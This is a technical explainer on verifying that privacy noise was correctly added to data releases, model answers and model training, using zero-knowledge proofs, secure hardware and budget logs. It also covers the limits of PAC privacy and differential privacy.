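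The verifier also supplies the seed, s, which contains one standard Gaussian number for each number in the output. The program computes the noise as A · s, where A is the Cholesky factor of Σ (A · Aᵀ = Σ). A verifier that knows Σ can therefore calculate A, compute the noise and subtract it from a single answer.

With the noise variances 6 and 3 from the example above, A multiplies the two seed numbers by √6 ≈ 2.45 and √3 ≈ 1.73. If the seed is (0.5, −1), the noise is (1.22, −1.73). When the provider releases (11.22, 18.27), the verifier subtracts the noise and gets the exact output, (10, 20). The proof is still valid, but the patients have no protection from the verifier.

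Sending only the hash would not fix this. In the K-means and SVM tests, the verifier chooses the sample datasets and knows the program, so it can run the same calculation and find Σ. The verifier also sends the provider the dataset for the final run, so the noise can protect that data only from third parties who see the result without the seed.

Zhu and colleagues note that PAC privacy's guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the noise distribution, as long as the noise itself stays hidden. The provider could therefore publish Σ and keep the seed secret, using the joint coin tosses described earlier so that it can't choose the seed.

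The implementation may also fail in the opposite direction. Repetto and colleagues treat RISC Zero's host as the verifier, but the host normally runs on the provider's machines. The provider would then supply the seed and could avoid adding noise by setting it to (0, 0). The proved code can't detect this because it can't tell whether its input is random.

### Databases and predictions

Other researchers have developed PAC privacy for databases and models without proving that the provider added the noise. They assume that the provider is honest, but their methods show what a proof would have to cover.

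*PAC-Private Databases* (Sridhar, Noguera and colleagues, 2026) applies PAC privacy to SQL queries. Of the 22 queries in the standard TPC-H benchmark, 19 don't directly reveal customer information. The paper's system handles all 19 without human analysis, while earlier work on differential privacy could handle at most 9 this way.

The system runs each query on 128 random halves of the customers, which is slow. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (Battiston, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gets the same kind of answer from one run. It hashes each customer's identifier into 64 bits, half of which are ones, and bit j decides whether the customer belongs to half j. A single pass over the table then updates 64 running totals at once. Queries take about twice as long as they do without privacy. The same method could help a proof, since the circuit would have to read the table only once.

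The formula limits membership guessing to 56.2% at a budget of 1/128, not 53% as they claim. A 53% limit requires a budget of about 1/512.

Their system can also draw new halves for every query, but then the privacy budget covers only one query, not a whole session. A user who asked 10,000 times for the count of 130 women could average the answers and typically come within about 1 of the true count. Zhu and colleagues keep one secret half for all questions. They warn that after enough redraws almost every person has been in at least one half, so an attacker who guesses "in" is nearly always right before seeing any answer.

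Their system for predictions works like this:

1. The provider draws 128 random halves of the training data, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and trains a model on each.
2. It secretly picks one model as the real one.
3. For each question, all 128 models give a label, and the provider measures how much the labels vary.
4. It adds noise of the required size to the real model's label and releases the label that comes out on top.

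An attacker can use earlier answers to choose its next question. Suppose it has narrowed the secret down to two of 128 models, and asks a question on which one of the two disagrees with the other 127 models. The variance of the labels is 32 times as large between the two remaining candidates as over all 128 models, so noise based on all 128 would be too small. The provider therefore tracks what an ideal attacker would believe after each answer and scales the next noise to those beliefs. Zhu and colleagues prove that the budgets then add up, however the attacker chooses its questions.

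The budget was 2⁻³² per answer, or about 0.00023 after a million answers, which limits the success rate of membership guessing to 51.08%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was 87.79%, compared with 97.37% for a model trained on all the data without noise and 95.80% for one trained on half of it.

Such a small budget can work because the noise is either absent or overwhelming. If all 128 models agree, the variance is 0 and the provider releases the label unchanged. If a single model disagrees, the noise has a standard deviation of about 5,800, while the two labels differ by only about 1.4, so either label is about equally likely to be released. Tightening the budget further barely affects accuracy, which was already 87.90% at 2⁻¹⁶. The loss of accuracy is much larger on tasks where the models disagree more often. Accuracy fell from 84.02% to 56.11% on photographs with 100 classes,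 and from 87.10% to 69.10% on deciding whether film reviews are positive.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked their own system with the best possible guessing rule. With a budget of 2⁻³², the attacker did no better than chance after a million questions. With a looser budget of 2⁻¹², the attacker identified every member correctly after 600,000 questions, so the provider has to set the budget according to how many questions it expects to answer.

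In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) extend the method to text, where every token is a separate release. They trained 128 small add-ons to the language model GPT-2, each on a different half of a private text collection, and had them vote on each token. The unmodified public model determines the candidate tokens. All the add-ons sample with the same public random numbers, because independent sampling would make them disagree by chance and cause needless noise.

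The system kept at least 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning on the private text, with membership guessing again limited to 51.08% after a million tokens. PMixED, a differentially private alternative, mixes the private models' predictions with a public model's. At matching limits on membership guessing, PMixED kept at most 56% of the improvement available to it without privacy, and 1% to 3% at a million tokens, while the PAC system kept 98%.

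Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also forced some of the models to memorise a canary, a made-up string. An attacker couldn't tell whether the real model was one of these, yet the system still produced the string, at essentially the same rate whether it was or not. This would be a serious failure for a hospital, because the system could print a sentence from a patient's record while still meeting its guarantee that nobody can tell whether her record was in the secret half.

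### The dispute with differential privacy

Several privacy researchers distrust any guarantee that depends on a distribution of the data. Three years before PAC privacy appeared, Steinke and Ullman (2020) argued in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* that assuming such a distribution means assuming something about what the attacker knows. That assumption may fail later, when the attacker learns something new, and by then nobody can take the release back. Their example is the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees who tested positive for COVID-19. A little noise would be enough if the data followed a normal distribution, but an average above a billion dollars would let everyone guess that Jeff Bezos had tested positive.

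Ted adds in *Why not differential privacy?* that definitions of this kind don't compose. Two releases may each be safe against an attacker with limited knowledge but reveal everything when combined.

PAC privacy with random halves avoids much of this, because the provider creates the randomness instead of assuming the data was drawn at random. The attacker in the game already knows every record in the pool. In the Amazon example, suppose one employee has $200 billion and the others have almost nothing. The average of a random half is about $4 billion if it includes him and about 0 if it doesn't, so its standard deviation is about $2 billion. At a budget of 1/128, the noise has a standard deviation of $16 billion. This makes the answer useless, but it hides whether he was in the half. Zhu and colleagues' result on adaptive questions also answers the objection about composition, as long as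 the secret half stays the same.

The guarantee is still weaker than differential privacy. Differential privacy hides whether a woman is in the hospital's database, while this form of PAC privacy assumes that the attacker knows she is in the pool and hides only whether the provider used her record. At a clinic that treats a single disease, her presence in the pool is itself sensitive because it suggests she has the disease. The basic bound also doesn't cover an attacker who learns some of the coin tosses, perhaps from an employee. Xiao and Devadas have a version for attackers with extra knowledge, but the provider would need to know what the attacker had learned.

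Mutual information is also an average, so a small value can still allow a rare but complete leak. With 128 possible halves, a program could publish which one is secret in one run out of 621 and stay within a budget of 1/128. Under differential privacy, that leak would require a δ of at least 0.0016, far above the usual 10⁻⁵. The budget alone doesn't rule out this failure, although noise from the formula doesn't cause it.

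Zhu and colleagues accept that differential privacy gives the stronger guarantee. They argue that PAC privacy is more practical where nobody can bound the sensitivity, and that it often needs less noise. When they equate the privacy of their million answers with an ε of 0.04, they compare only the limits on how well an attacker can guess membership. The system doesn't satisfy differential privacy at that ε.

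Another objection is that PAC privacy adds more noise than it needs. In *Residual-PAC Privacy*, Zhang and Vorobeychik prove that the bound with the logarithm is exact only if the output without noise follows a Gaussian distribution. Otherwise the provider wastes part of its privacy budget. They propose optimising the noise against a simulated attacker that tries to recover the data, and report better accuracy in their experiments than with either PAC privacy or differential privacy.

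This flaw reduces accuracy but doesn't endanger anyone's privacy. Some of the waste also occurs simply because the formula leaves part of the budget unused. In the example with variances 4 and 1, it used only 0.40 of the 0.5 budget. Noise variances of about 4.5 and 2.3 would use all of it even under the Gaussian bound. At budgets as small as 2⁻³², both kinds of waste almost disappear because the three parts of the inequality for a single number become nearly equal.

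Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani nevertheless estimated the real leakage at about 17% of what their system counted, probably because it counts the full amount for every token, even when all the models agree and the token reveals nothing. The optimised noise would also be harder to prove, since the circuit would have to check the result of an optimisation instead of a short formula.

### Joining the two proofs

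Nobody appears to have published a system that proves both that a neural network computed an answer and that the provider added the right noise to it. The inference systems that *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) cites, such as zkCNN and zkLLM, prove that a model produced an output from an input, but do not cover added noise. The system of Repetto and colleagues comes closest, but none of its three programs is a neural network. None of the four vendors that Ansari reviewed sold zero-knowledge proofs of inference, even without noise.

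The parts exist separately. For Zhu and colleagues' method, a provider would have to:

1. commit to all 128 models and to the number of the secret one before the first question;
2. prove the label that each of the 128 models gives;
3. prove that it calculated the variance and the noise size from those labels and from its record of what an attacker would believe;
4. prove that it made the noise from a jointly tossed seed, added it to the secret model's label, and released the winner.

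Item 2 would require most of the computing. At FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times, proving 128 models would take roughly 9,000 to 12,000 times as much computing as producing a single answer without a proof. This might be practical for a small image classifier.

A provider could also prove the noise once instead of for every answer. Zhu and colleagues used their system to label 210,000 public images, kept the 40% of labels that passed a confidence test, and trained a new model on them. The new model reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than the noisy answers it learned from. Anyone can query it without limit because it depends on the private data only through the labels. Guesses about whether an example was in the private data were right less than 50.49% of the time. The provider would need to prove about 27 million small inferences and the training of the new model. After that,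 an ordinary proof of inference would be enough for each answer.

Even then, the provider would have to prove how it trained the 128 models. Otherwise it could train one model on every patient's data and commit to 128 copies of it. The copies would always agree, so the formula would give a noise level of zero, and every proof on the list would be valid.

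## How is noise added during training proved?

A provider that adds noise while training a model doesn't have to add any to the answers. Suppose the trained weights satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and the provider computes every answer using only those weights and the user's question. For a given question, each set of possible answers corresponds to the set of weights that would produce it, and differential privacy already limits how much one patient's record can change the probability that training produces weights in that set. The provider can therefore answer any number of questions without raising ε. Privacy researchers call this property post-processing.

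The protection fails if the provider uses a different model to answer, or looks at the patients' records while answering. A proof of inference rules out both, as long as it refers to the same committed weights as the proof of training.

### One step of private training

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. For each example in a batch, the provider computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how the model's error on that example changes as the weight rises. It then moves the weights in the opposite direction. DP-SGD limits each example's influence and adds noise. Take a model with the weights (1, 2) and a batch of three patients:

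1. The provider draws the three patients at random and computes their gradients, (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.6, 0.8).
2. It shortens any gradient that is longer than the clipping norm C, here 1. The first has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). The others have lengths 0.5 and 1 and stay the same.
3. It adds the three up, which gives (0.3, 2.0).
4. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ · C to each number. With σ = 1.1, a draw might be (0.9, −0.5), which gives (1.2, 1.5).
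5. It divides by 3, multiplies by a small learning rate, say 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weights, which become (0.96, 1.95).

After clipping, removing one patient changes the sum by a vector of length at most 1, however unusual her record is. Choosing patients at random for each step reduces the privacy loss further. If a step has a privacy loss of ε = 0.5 for a patient who is certain to be included, the loss is only about 0.0065 for a patient with a 1% chance of being included, provided nobody learns whether she was. A public formula, called a privacy accountant, calculates the total ε from the sampling rate, σ and the number of steps.

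*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists ways a provider could break these rules while claiming to follow them. It could skip the clipping, use too little noise, reuse old noise, draw larger batches than it declared, or follow the rules in only some steps. A proof therefore has to cover the random draw of each batch, each gradient, the clipping, the noise and the update, and show that every step starts from the weights the previous one produced.

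The provider must also prove that it computed the gradients correctly, because the noise is only enough to hide a single vector of length 1. Otherwise, it could replace all 4,096 gradients in a batch with the same vector, which points one way if a particular woman is in the data and the opposite way if she isn't. Every vector would pass the length check, but her record would change the sum by 8,192 instead of 1.

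### Proving every step to an auditor

*Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of DP-SGD. The provider and an auditor agree on the training settings, the provider commits to its data, and both contribute to the random seed. One large circuit then covers all the training steps, and the auditor computes ε from the public settings.

In this system's commitments, the auditor holds a secret string Δ for the whole proof and a fresh random string K for each committed bit. The provider holds the bit x and a tag M, which equals K if x is 0 and K XOR Δ if x is 1. With Δ = 1011 and K = 0110, the tag for x = 1 is 1101. To change the bit to 0, the provider would have to produce 0110, which it can't work out without knowing Δ. With four binary digits it would guess correctly one time in 16, but real systems use far longer strings. Operations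 on these commitments are fast, but the auditor has to stay online, and the proof convinces nobody else, because anyone who knows the auditor's secrets could forge the tags.

The researchers trained classifiers for the photographs in CIFAR-10, with δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Proving time | Test accuracy | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 80% | 0.18 |
| 25 hours | 88% | 0.28 |
| 100 hours | 91% | 0.55 |

More training steps, up to 225 here, improve the model but weaken the privacy guarantee. The accuracy also depends on a large neural network, trained on public photographs, that turns each image into a list of features. The proof does not have to cover this network, only a logistic regression, a single layer of weights, on top of those features. A hospital could use the same approach if a good public network existed for its kind of images.

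Proving the gradients and clipping takes almost all of the time. With 4,096 features, this took about 1.5 seconds per example, while proving the noise took 4.6 seconds for a whole batch. In a batch of 4,096 examples, the noise accounts for less than 0.1% of the proving time.

The system shuffles the data and cuts it into batches, but the accountant calculates the certified ε as if the provider drew each example independently. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, which is common in practice, and write that proving independent draws would add negligible overhead.

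### A chain of proofs that anyone can check

VeriDP removes the auditor. It proves each training step separately and links the proofs, a technique called incrementally verifiable computation. The proof for step 3 shows that the provider computed step 3 correctly and has a valid proof for step 2, which in turn covers step 1. Checking the last proof therefore verifies every step, and that proof stays at about 4 KB however long the training takes.

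Confidential-DPproof's circuit covers every training step, so Abdolmaleki and colleagues are mistaken when they argue that it certifies only the total privacy budget and would therefore let a provider skip the noise in some steps. The real advantage of VeriDP is that anyone can check its certificate at any time.

They tested three image classifiers on a single processor core, with 20 batches each. The last column extrapolates these times to one full pass over the training images, assuming that the time per batch stays constant, as it nearly did in their longer tests.

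| Model | Weights | Proving 20 batches | Checking | Proving one full pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 101,770 | 53 seconds | 3.2 ms | 1.4 hours |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 421,642 | 3.6 minutes | 2.4 ms | 5.7 hours |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 photographs | 11.2 million | 86 minutes | 5.0 ms | 4.7 days |

Twenty batches of 32 images make 640 images, about 1% of one pass through the training set. Training a network like ResNet-18 usually takes dozens of passes, and proving 50 would take almost eight months on this setup. More processor cores would help, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues say memory is the main obstacle to larger runs.

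These times may also leave out the slowest part, proving the gradients. The protocol requires a proof of every gradient, but according to the paper, the program generates four proofs per batch, for the clipping, the averaging, the noise and the weight update. If it doesn't prove the gradients, the trick with 4,096 identical vectors would work.

VeriDP also does not require the provider to choose training examples at random. The protocol shows that each example belongs to the committed dataset, and it ties each batch to a number that goes into the seed, but the provider could still put one woman's record in all 20 batches. With the usual DP-SGD noise at σ = 1.1, her ε would then be about 25 at δ = 10⁻⁵, while the paper reports 2.92.

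VeriDP also can't yet certify a hidden model. Its definition makes the final weights public, and the protocol publishes the weights after every step, although the paper says they will be hidden. This doesn't weaken the patients' privacy, because DP-SGD's guarantee holds even if someone sees every intermediate model. But a provider that sells answers from a secret model would need a version that ends with a commitment to the final weights, so that its proofs of inference can refer to that commitment.

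### Checking the result instead of the steps

The best weights take many steps to find but can be checked in one. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its error on a record x is (w − x)²/2, so the gradient is w − x. The records are 2, 4 and 9, and the provider claims that w = 5 gives the lowest total error. The gradients at 5 are 3, 1 and −4, which add up to 0, so the claim is true however many steps the provider took to find 5. This check works for convex errors because their gradient is zero only where the error is lowest.

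*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* builds a private training method around this check. The provider can't publish the bottom of the bowl itself, since one record may move it. The method therefore adds a penalty for straying from a starting point, which makes the bowl steeper and limits how far one record can move its bottom. This is called regularisation. For 60,000 images, training has 16 phases:

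1. The provider commits to the data and uses half of it in the first phase, a quarter in the second, and so on.
2. In each phase, it finds weights that nearly minimise the error plus the penalty, using any method it likes, and commits to them.
3. It proves that the average gradient at those weights, including the penalty, is close to zero. This takes one gradient per image.
4. The provider and the verifier jointly generate committed noise, and both add it to the committed weights. The noisy weights are the starting point for the next phase, which has a stronger penalty and a quarter of the noise.

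With n examples and d weights, the verifier checks n gradients and about d · log₂(n) noise values. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is 60,000 gradients and 12,544 noise values. The provider doesn't have to prove any random draws. It can even use other patients' records to choose among nearly optimal weights, because the weights that pass the check are so close together that the noise hides which ones it chose.

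The privacy guarantee depends on how close to zero the gradient has to be. If no example's gradient can be longer than L, and a phase uses m examples, the training method requires an average gradient no longer than 2L/(16m). The paper's verification procedure leaves out the 16, so by the paper's accounting, a verifier that followed it literally could accept a model whose ε is about eight times the promised value.

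Verification with the new method took about 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for Confidential-DPproof on the same collection of handwritten digits. The new method checks 60,000 gradients instead of 225,280, which is 3.75 times fewer. The paper claims a more than fourfold saving because it multiplies 4,096 by 55 incorrectly. The rest of the difference comes from checking each gradient faster, in about 0.2 seconds instead of 1.6. The method accounts for only part of the 33-fold gain, because the tests used different hardware and the new method was tested on a simpler model that gives only yes-or-no answers.

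The paper also reports that verification takes only 24% longer over a 100-megabit connection than on one machine. But it gives the total traffic as 132,237 gigabits, which would take 15 days to send at that speed, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

The method works only for convex error functions, so it can't prove the training of a whole neural network. A provider could use it for the last layer of a network that learned from public data, as in Confidential-DPproof. The time needed grows in proportion to the number of records, so a million records would take about two days if the time per gradient stayed the same. The paper compares the method's accuracy with that of other methods only in theory. The design lets anyone check the proof if the random bits come from a public beacon, but the program uses commitments that only the auditor can check, as Confidential-DPproof does, so outsiders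 can't yet check its output.

A similar check can show that a provider removed a patient's data from a model after she withdrew consent. The provider adjusts the model to fit the remaining records, proves that the average gradient on them is close to zero, and adds fresh committed noise. The proof needs one gradient per remaining record, and the method works only if the error curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

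### Fitting a line to 50,000 records

Some models need no training steps. *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Machine-Learning* (Ray and El Jazmi, 2025) proves a private linear regression, which fits a straight line that predicts a patient's insurance bill from their age. The paper uses a method that adds Laplace noise to two sums over the records, divides one by the other to get the slope, and then adds more noise to the intercept, the point where the line starts. With ε = 2, proving the result for 50,000 synthetic hospital records took about 6 minutes on a laptop's graphics processor, and verifying it took 0.17 seconds.

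One implementation is an ordinary program for RISC Zero's zkVM. Using fixed-point instead of floating-point arithmetic cut the proving time from 858 seconds to 360. Compiling the patients' records into the program, instead of having it read them as input, cut the work of loading them from 232 million processor cycles to about 640. However, the image ID, the hash that identifies the program, then depends on the records, so an outsider who has only the source code can't compute it and must trust someone who holds the data to say which ID is right.

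Ray and El Jazmi assume that the verifier already has the records, so their proof protects the verifier from careless or dishonest computation. This suits a hospital that sends its own data to a cloud company and wants to check the company's work.

The laptop could prove at most 1,400 records at a time, so the full dataset needs 36 proofs, each covering one group of records, and the verifier averages the 36 lines. Each person appears in only one group, so ε stays at 2, but each group's sums need as much noise as the whole dataset's would. After averaging, the noise affects the line roughly six times as much as it would with a single proof of the full dataset.

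The published results also suggest that the program reuses its noise. A table of ten intermediate results gives the intercept with and without noise, and the difference is 0.91 every time. If a provider released such a series, anyone who learned one exact value could recover the others.

### Fine-tuning language models

Proofs of training now exist for much larger models, but without privacy noise. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that one such system needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The system keeps most of the model fixed and trains only a small add-on. A run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours to prove, and with DP-SGD the proof would also have to cover clipping every example's gradient. Proofs that need less computation check only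 that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses, which doesn't show whether the provider added noise.

Ge and colleagues consider zero-knowledge proofs impractical for realistic training and use secure chips instead. Ordinary graphics processors compute and clip the gradients. A program in a secure processor keeps the weights and the random seed, adds the noise, and recomputes a random sample of the steps. Fine-tuning two language models this way took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than private training without checks. Running all training inside the secure processor would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long.

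Checking only a sample of steps can miss a few forged ones. If the secure processor recomputes one step in ten, a provider that forges 50 steps has a 0.5% chance of going undetected. Ge and colleagues tolerate fewer than 50 forged steps, at most 1% of each large run, because their experiments suggest that a provider gains little from them. When 50 forged steps steered the model towards one trained without noise, scores rose by less than a point on every task except one, where they rose by 2.3 points. Attempts to guess who was in the training data succeeded no more often than without the forged steps.

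Their worst-case formula is much less reassuring. With 50,000 records and forged gradients in 1% of the steps, it allows ε for one targeted person to grow about 10,000-fold. They argue that a company seeking a better model has no reason to forge gradients this way, since exposing one person doesn't improve accuracy. But that doesn't rule out a provider or rogue employee who wants a particular patient's record.

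## What can still go wrong when every proof is valid?

Even if the cryptography is flawless, the noise has exactly the right distribution and the verifier has checked every proof, privacy and accuracy still depend on things outside the proofs. The 2023 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais) arranges the factors that affect privacy in a pyramid. At the top are ε and the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one record. In the middle are the correctness of the algorithm, side channels and security. At the bottom are access control, assumptions about who might attack, and how the organisation collected the data. Each level depends on the ones below it. A proof of noise mainly covers the correctness of the algorithm. It also fixes the value of ε, but doesn't show that the value is a good one.

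### False, missing or unapproved records

A commitment stops the provider from changing records later, but the records may have been false or incomplete from the start. If 130 women in a database have the condition and the provider adds 40 invented ones before committing, the count becomes 170, and the proof for a noisy answer of 171 is valid. The provider could also leave out 40 real patients.

These tricks harm the researchers who rely on the count. They don't weaken the privacy of the patients in the database, because differential privacy protects each one even from an attacker who knows, or made up, every other record.

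The remedy is to have someone other than the provider vouch for the data with a digital signature, in one of two ways:

- The laboratory that made each diagnosis signs the record. The provider then proves that every committed record has a valid signature, without showing the record or the signature. It can no longer invent patients, but it can still leave some out, because the remaining signatures stay valid. The circuit also has to check one signature per record.
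- The hospital group commits to the whole list, signs the commitment once, and gives the provider the records along with the secret randomness it needs for its proofs. The verifier checks that one signature outside the circuit. Any added or missing record would change the commitment.

A signature shows who vouched for a record. If a doctor enters the wrong diagnosis, the hospital will sign the incorrect record, and no cryptographic method can detect the error.

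According to *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), existing systems can prove that a provider followed a training procedure, but not that the data came from an approved source. *ZKPROV* aims to let a doctor who asks about the life expectancy of one hospital's breast cancer patients confirm that the answer comes from a model trained on that hospital's records. An authority signs information about each approved dataset, and the provider proves that its model is tied to a signed dataset without revealing the model or the data.

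The proof skips the individual training steps, so it takes less than a second to produce but can't show that the provider clipped any gradients or added any noise. Namazi and colleagues describe their evidence as statistical evidence that the model could not have reached its weights without exposure to the approved data. This doesn't rule out that the provider also trained on unapproved records. A full proof of DP-SGD on a signed dataset would close both gaps if the starting weights were public, but at VeriDP's speed on one processor core, it would take months for a network the size of ResNet-18.

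### One person with several records

Differential privacy compares databases that differ in one record. A woman who visited the hospital five times may have five records, and removing her then removes all five. Let D₀ be a database with k of her records, and remove them one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k. Each removal costs a factor of e^ε and an added δ:

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

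≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε)

and after all k removals

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

The last bracket has k terms, none larger than e^((k−1)ε). She therefore gets a guarantee with kε in place of ε and k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ in place of δ. For a promise of ε = 0.55 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per record, this gives:

| Her records | ε for her | δ for her | Highest certainty that she is in the data, starting from 50% |
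|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 10⁻⁵ | 63.4% |
| 5 | 2.75 | 5 · e^2.2 · 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.00045 | 94.0% |
| 20 | 11 | 20 · e^10.45 · 10⁻⁵ ≈ 6.9 | 100% |

With 20 records, the guarantee gives no protection because δ is 6.9. No probability exceeds 1, so every program satisfies the inequality, including one that prints all her records. Adding up the terms in the bracket exactly gives a δ of 0.82, which would still allow a program to print them about 80% of the time. Laplace noise does better because its δ is still 0 for 20 records, but an ε of 11 still allows an attacker to go from 1% certainty to 99.8%.

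As with joins, the provider can cap the number of records per person and scale the noise to the cap. It can easily prove a cap of five, for example, by sorting the records by patient number inside the circuit and showing that no row has the same patient number as the row five places below it.

The circuit can only count patient numbers, and one woman may have two if she registered under both her maiden and married names. Online services have the same problem. Desfontaines notes in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* that a "user" can mean a device, an account or a household, so someone with two phones may get weaker protection. A hospital's best remedy is to merge duplicate records before it signs the data.

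Some providers protect a unit even smaller than a record. Desfontaines lists a Google system that looks for new words typed on Gboard. It protects each word with ε = 0.32 and accepts up to 60 words from one person in 60 days. For all 60 words together, the rule above gives ε = 19.2, a much weaker guarantee.

Other guarantees cover a period of time. In an example by Desfontaines, one system protects each day of a person's data with ε = 0.2 and another protects each month with ε = 3. The first is stronger for any one day, but its ε adds up to 6 over 30 days, so the second is stronger for a month. The value of ε also depends on whether the privacy definition considers removing a record or replacing it with another. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so the same noise can have an ε twice as large under the replacement definition.

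Duplicates cause a different problem under PAC privacy, where the provider hides which random half of a pool it used. Suppose a woman has five records in the pool and the provider tosses a separate coin to decide whether to use each one. It will use at least one of them 97% of the time, so a guess that it used her data is almost always right. The same is true if the provider keeps drawing new halves.

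### Who keeps the running total?

Each proof covers one release, but privacy losses add up across releases. If the provider retrains its model every month on the same patients, each time with ε = 0.55 and a valid proof, the ε values add up to 6.6 after a year. The limit on an attacker's certainty then rises from 63% to 99.9%.

Several users can also combine their answers. LinkedIn lets marketers query statistics about the people who engage with their posts. According to Desfontaines, each query has ε = 0.15, and a monthly cap limits each analyst to a total ε of 34.9. Two analysts who share their answers could therefore reach 69.8. LinkedIn gives the same noisy answer to the same query all day, which makes repeating a question less useful but doesn't limit the total ε over different questions.

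If every release has a public ε, anyone can add them up without a proof. The difficulty is to know that the list of releases is complete. A hospital group could set up a public log for this:

1. It signs one commitment to the data and a total budget, say ε = 3.
2. For each release, the provider posts the signed commitment, the ε it spent and the proof.
3. The log's operator refuses any entry that would bring the total above 3.
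4. Users reject any answer that isn't in the log.

Without the signature, the provider could commit to the same records again with new randomness, and the new commitment would look like a different database with an unspent privacy budget. Hospital data also changes every day, so the group has to carry over the total budget already spent each time it signs an updated list. Otherwise, a patient whose record stays the same for a year would be exposed to 365 separate budgets.

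The log doesn't cover what a patient's other hospital publishes. If two providers each hold her records and each publish results with ε = 3, her total privacy loss can reach ε = 6 even though both kept their promises. Only an organisation that knows which databases contain her records could track that total.

Valid proofs also don't cover answers released without one. The provider might run an internal dashboard with exact counts of patients with a condition, or sell exact answers to a customer who doesn't ask for proofs. If the dashboard shows 130 on Monday and 129 on Tuesday, and an employee knows that the only change was one woman withdrawing her record, the employee learns that she had the condition, despite the noise in the proved answers. Users who insist on proofs protect themselves from bad answers, but they can't stop other people from buying exact ones.

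Unlogged answers do extra harm under the PAC-privacy method of Zhu and colleagues, which sets each noise level based on the history of earlier answers. If the provider omits some of those answers, it will calculate a noise level that is too low and prove that it added that much noise. The proof therefore has to start from a committed history that users can check against the answers they received.

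A limit on total privacy loss can be enforced only if every use of the data counts against it. Google's system for Recorder comes closest to this among the designs described earlier, because the program that holds the decryption keys also keeps the count. It relies on trust in the chips to cover what the proofs don't.

### What the provider sees and keeps

In most of the systems described so far, the provider holds the patients' records in readable form, and no proof can stop it from selling them. A proof also cannot show that the provider deleted a copy, because copying changes neither the original nor its commitment.

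Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw data would "completely nullify" any differential privacy guarantee for that data. They advise organisations to store sensitive data with strong security and access controls, or not at all. A cloud company that publishes only noisy answers with valid proofs still fails to protect patients if it leaves its database open to hackers.

The other remedies, such as splitting records between servers or encrypting them for a program in secure hardware, keep readable records away from the provider. People can also add noise to their data before sending it, as Apple has its customers' devices do, but this makes the results much less accurate. If each of 1,000 people adds Laplace noise of scale 2 to a 0 or 1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 89, compared with 2.8 if the provider adds the noise once.

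The noise limits what an answer reveals about the people in the training data, but it does not protect the person asking the question. If a doctor sends a patient's X-ray to the hidden model to ask whether it shows pneumonia, the provider still receives the X-ray, perhaps with a name on it. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the X-ray from outsiders who check the proof later, but the provider needs to see it to run the model, unless the doctor uses a system that computes on split or encrypted inputs.

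If the provider trains its next model on the doctor's X-ray, the patient's privacy depends on whether the provider includes the X-ray in the new commitment and proves that the new training added the promised noise.

### Correct computation, wrong answer

A proof of inference would still be valid if the committed model mistook a shadow for pneumonia. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues warn in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) that a model that passes a cryptographic audit may not keep the certified property, such as its accuracy, on fresh data. Auditors should therefore use test data that is independent of the model.

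The same amount of noise distorts small counts more than large ones. With Laplace noise of scale 2, a count of 4,000 is typically off by less than 0.1%, while a count of 6 is typically off by almost half. Patients with rare diseases and members of small ethnic groups therefore get the least reliable statistics, and they also have the most to lose from weak privacy. In NIST's announcement of the final guidelines, co-author Gary Howarth said that small groups stand out more in the data and may need more noise.

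Tidying up the noisy answers can add further error. Providers often replace negative counts with zero, since a village can't have −2 patients. Near and Darais list this as a source of bias. If a village has no cases, noise of scale 2 gives a positive count about as often as a negative one, so replacing the negatives with zero raises the average from about 0 to about 1. A map of 500 such villages would show nearly 500 patients who don't exist. Like any post-processing, this step doesn't weaken privacy, so a privacy proof doesn't rule it out.

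### Is the promised ε small enough?

A provider can prove ε = 20 as easily as ε = 0.5. Desfontaines keeps a list of the values that organisations have published, and they vary widely:

| Release | What the guarantee protects | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | One user | 0.2 |
| Wikimedia, page views since February 2023 | One user's activity on one day | 0.72 |
| LinkedIn, estimates of users' race and ethnicity | One user | 4.5 |
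| Israel's Ministry of Health, births in 2014 | One birth | 9.98 |
| Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration, human trafficking | One victim | 12 |
| Apple, newly typed words | One user's activity on one day | 16 |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics | One user's data for one month, against one analyst | 34.9 |

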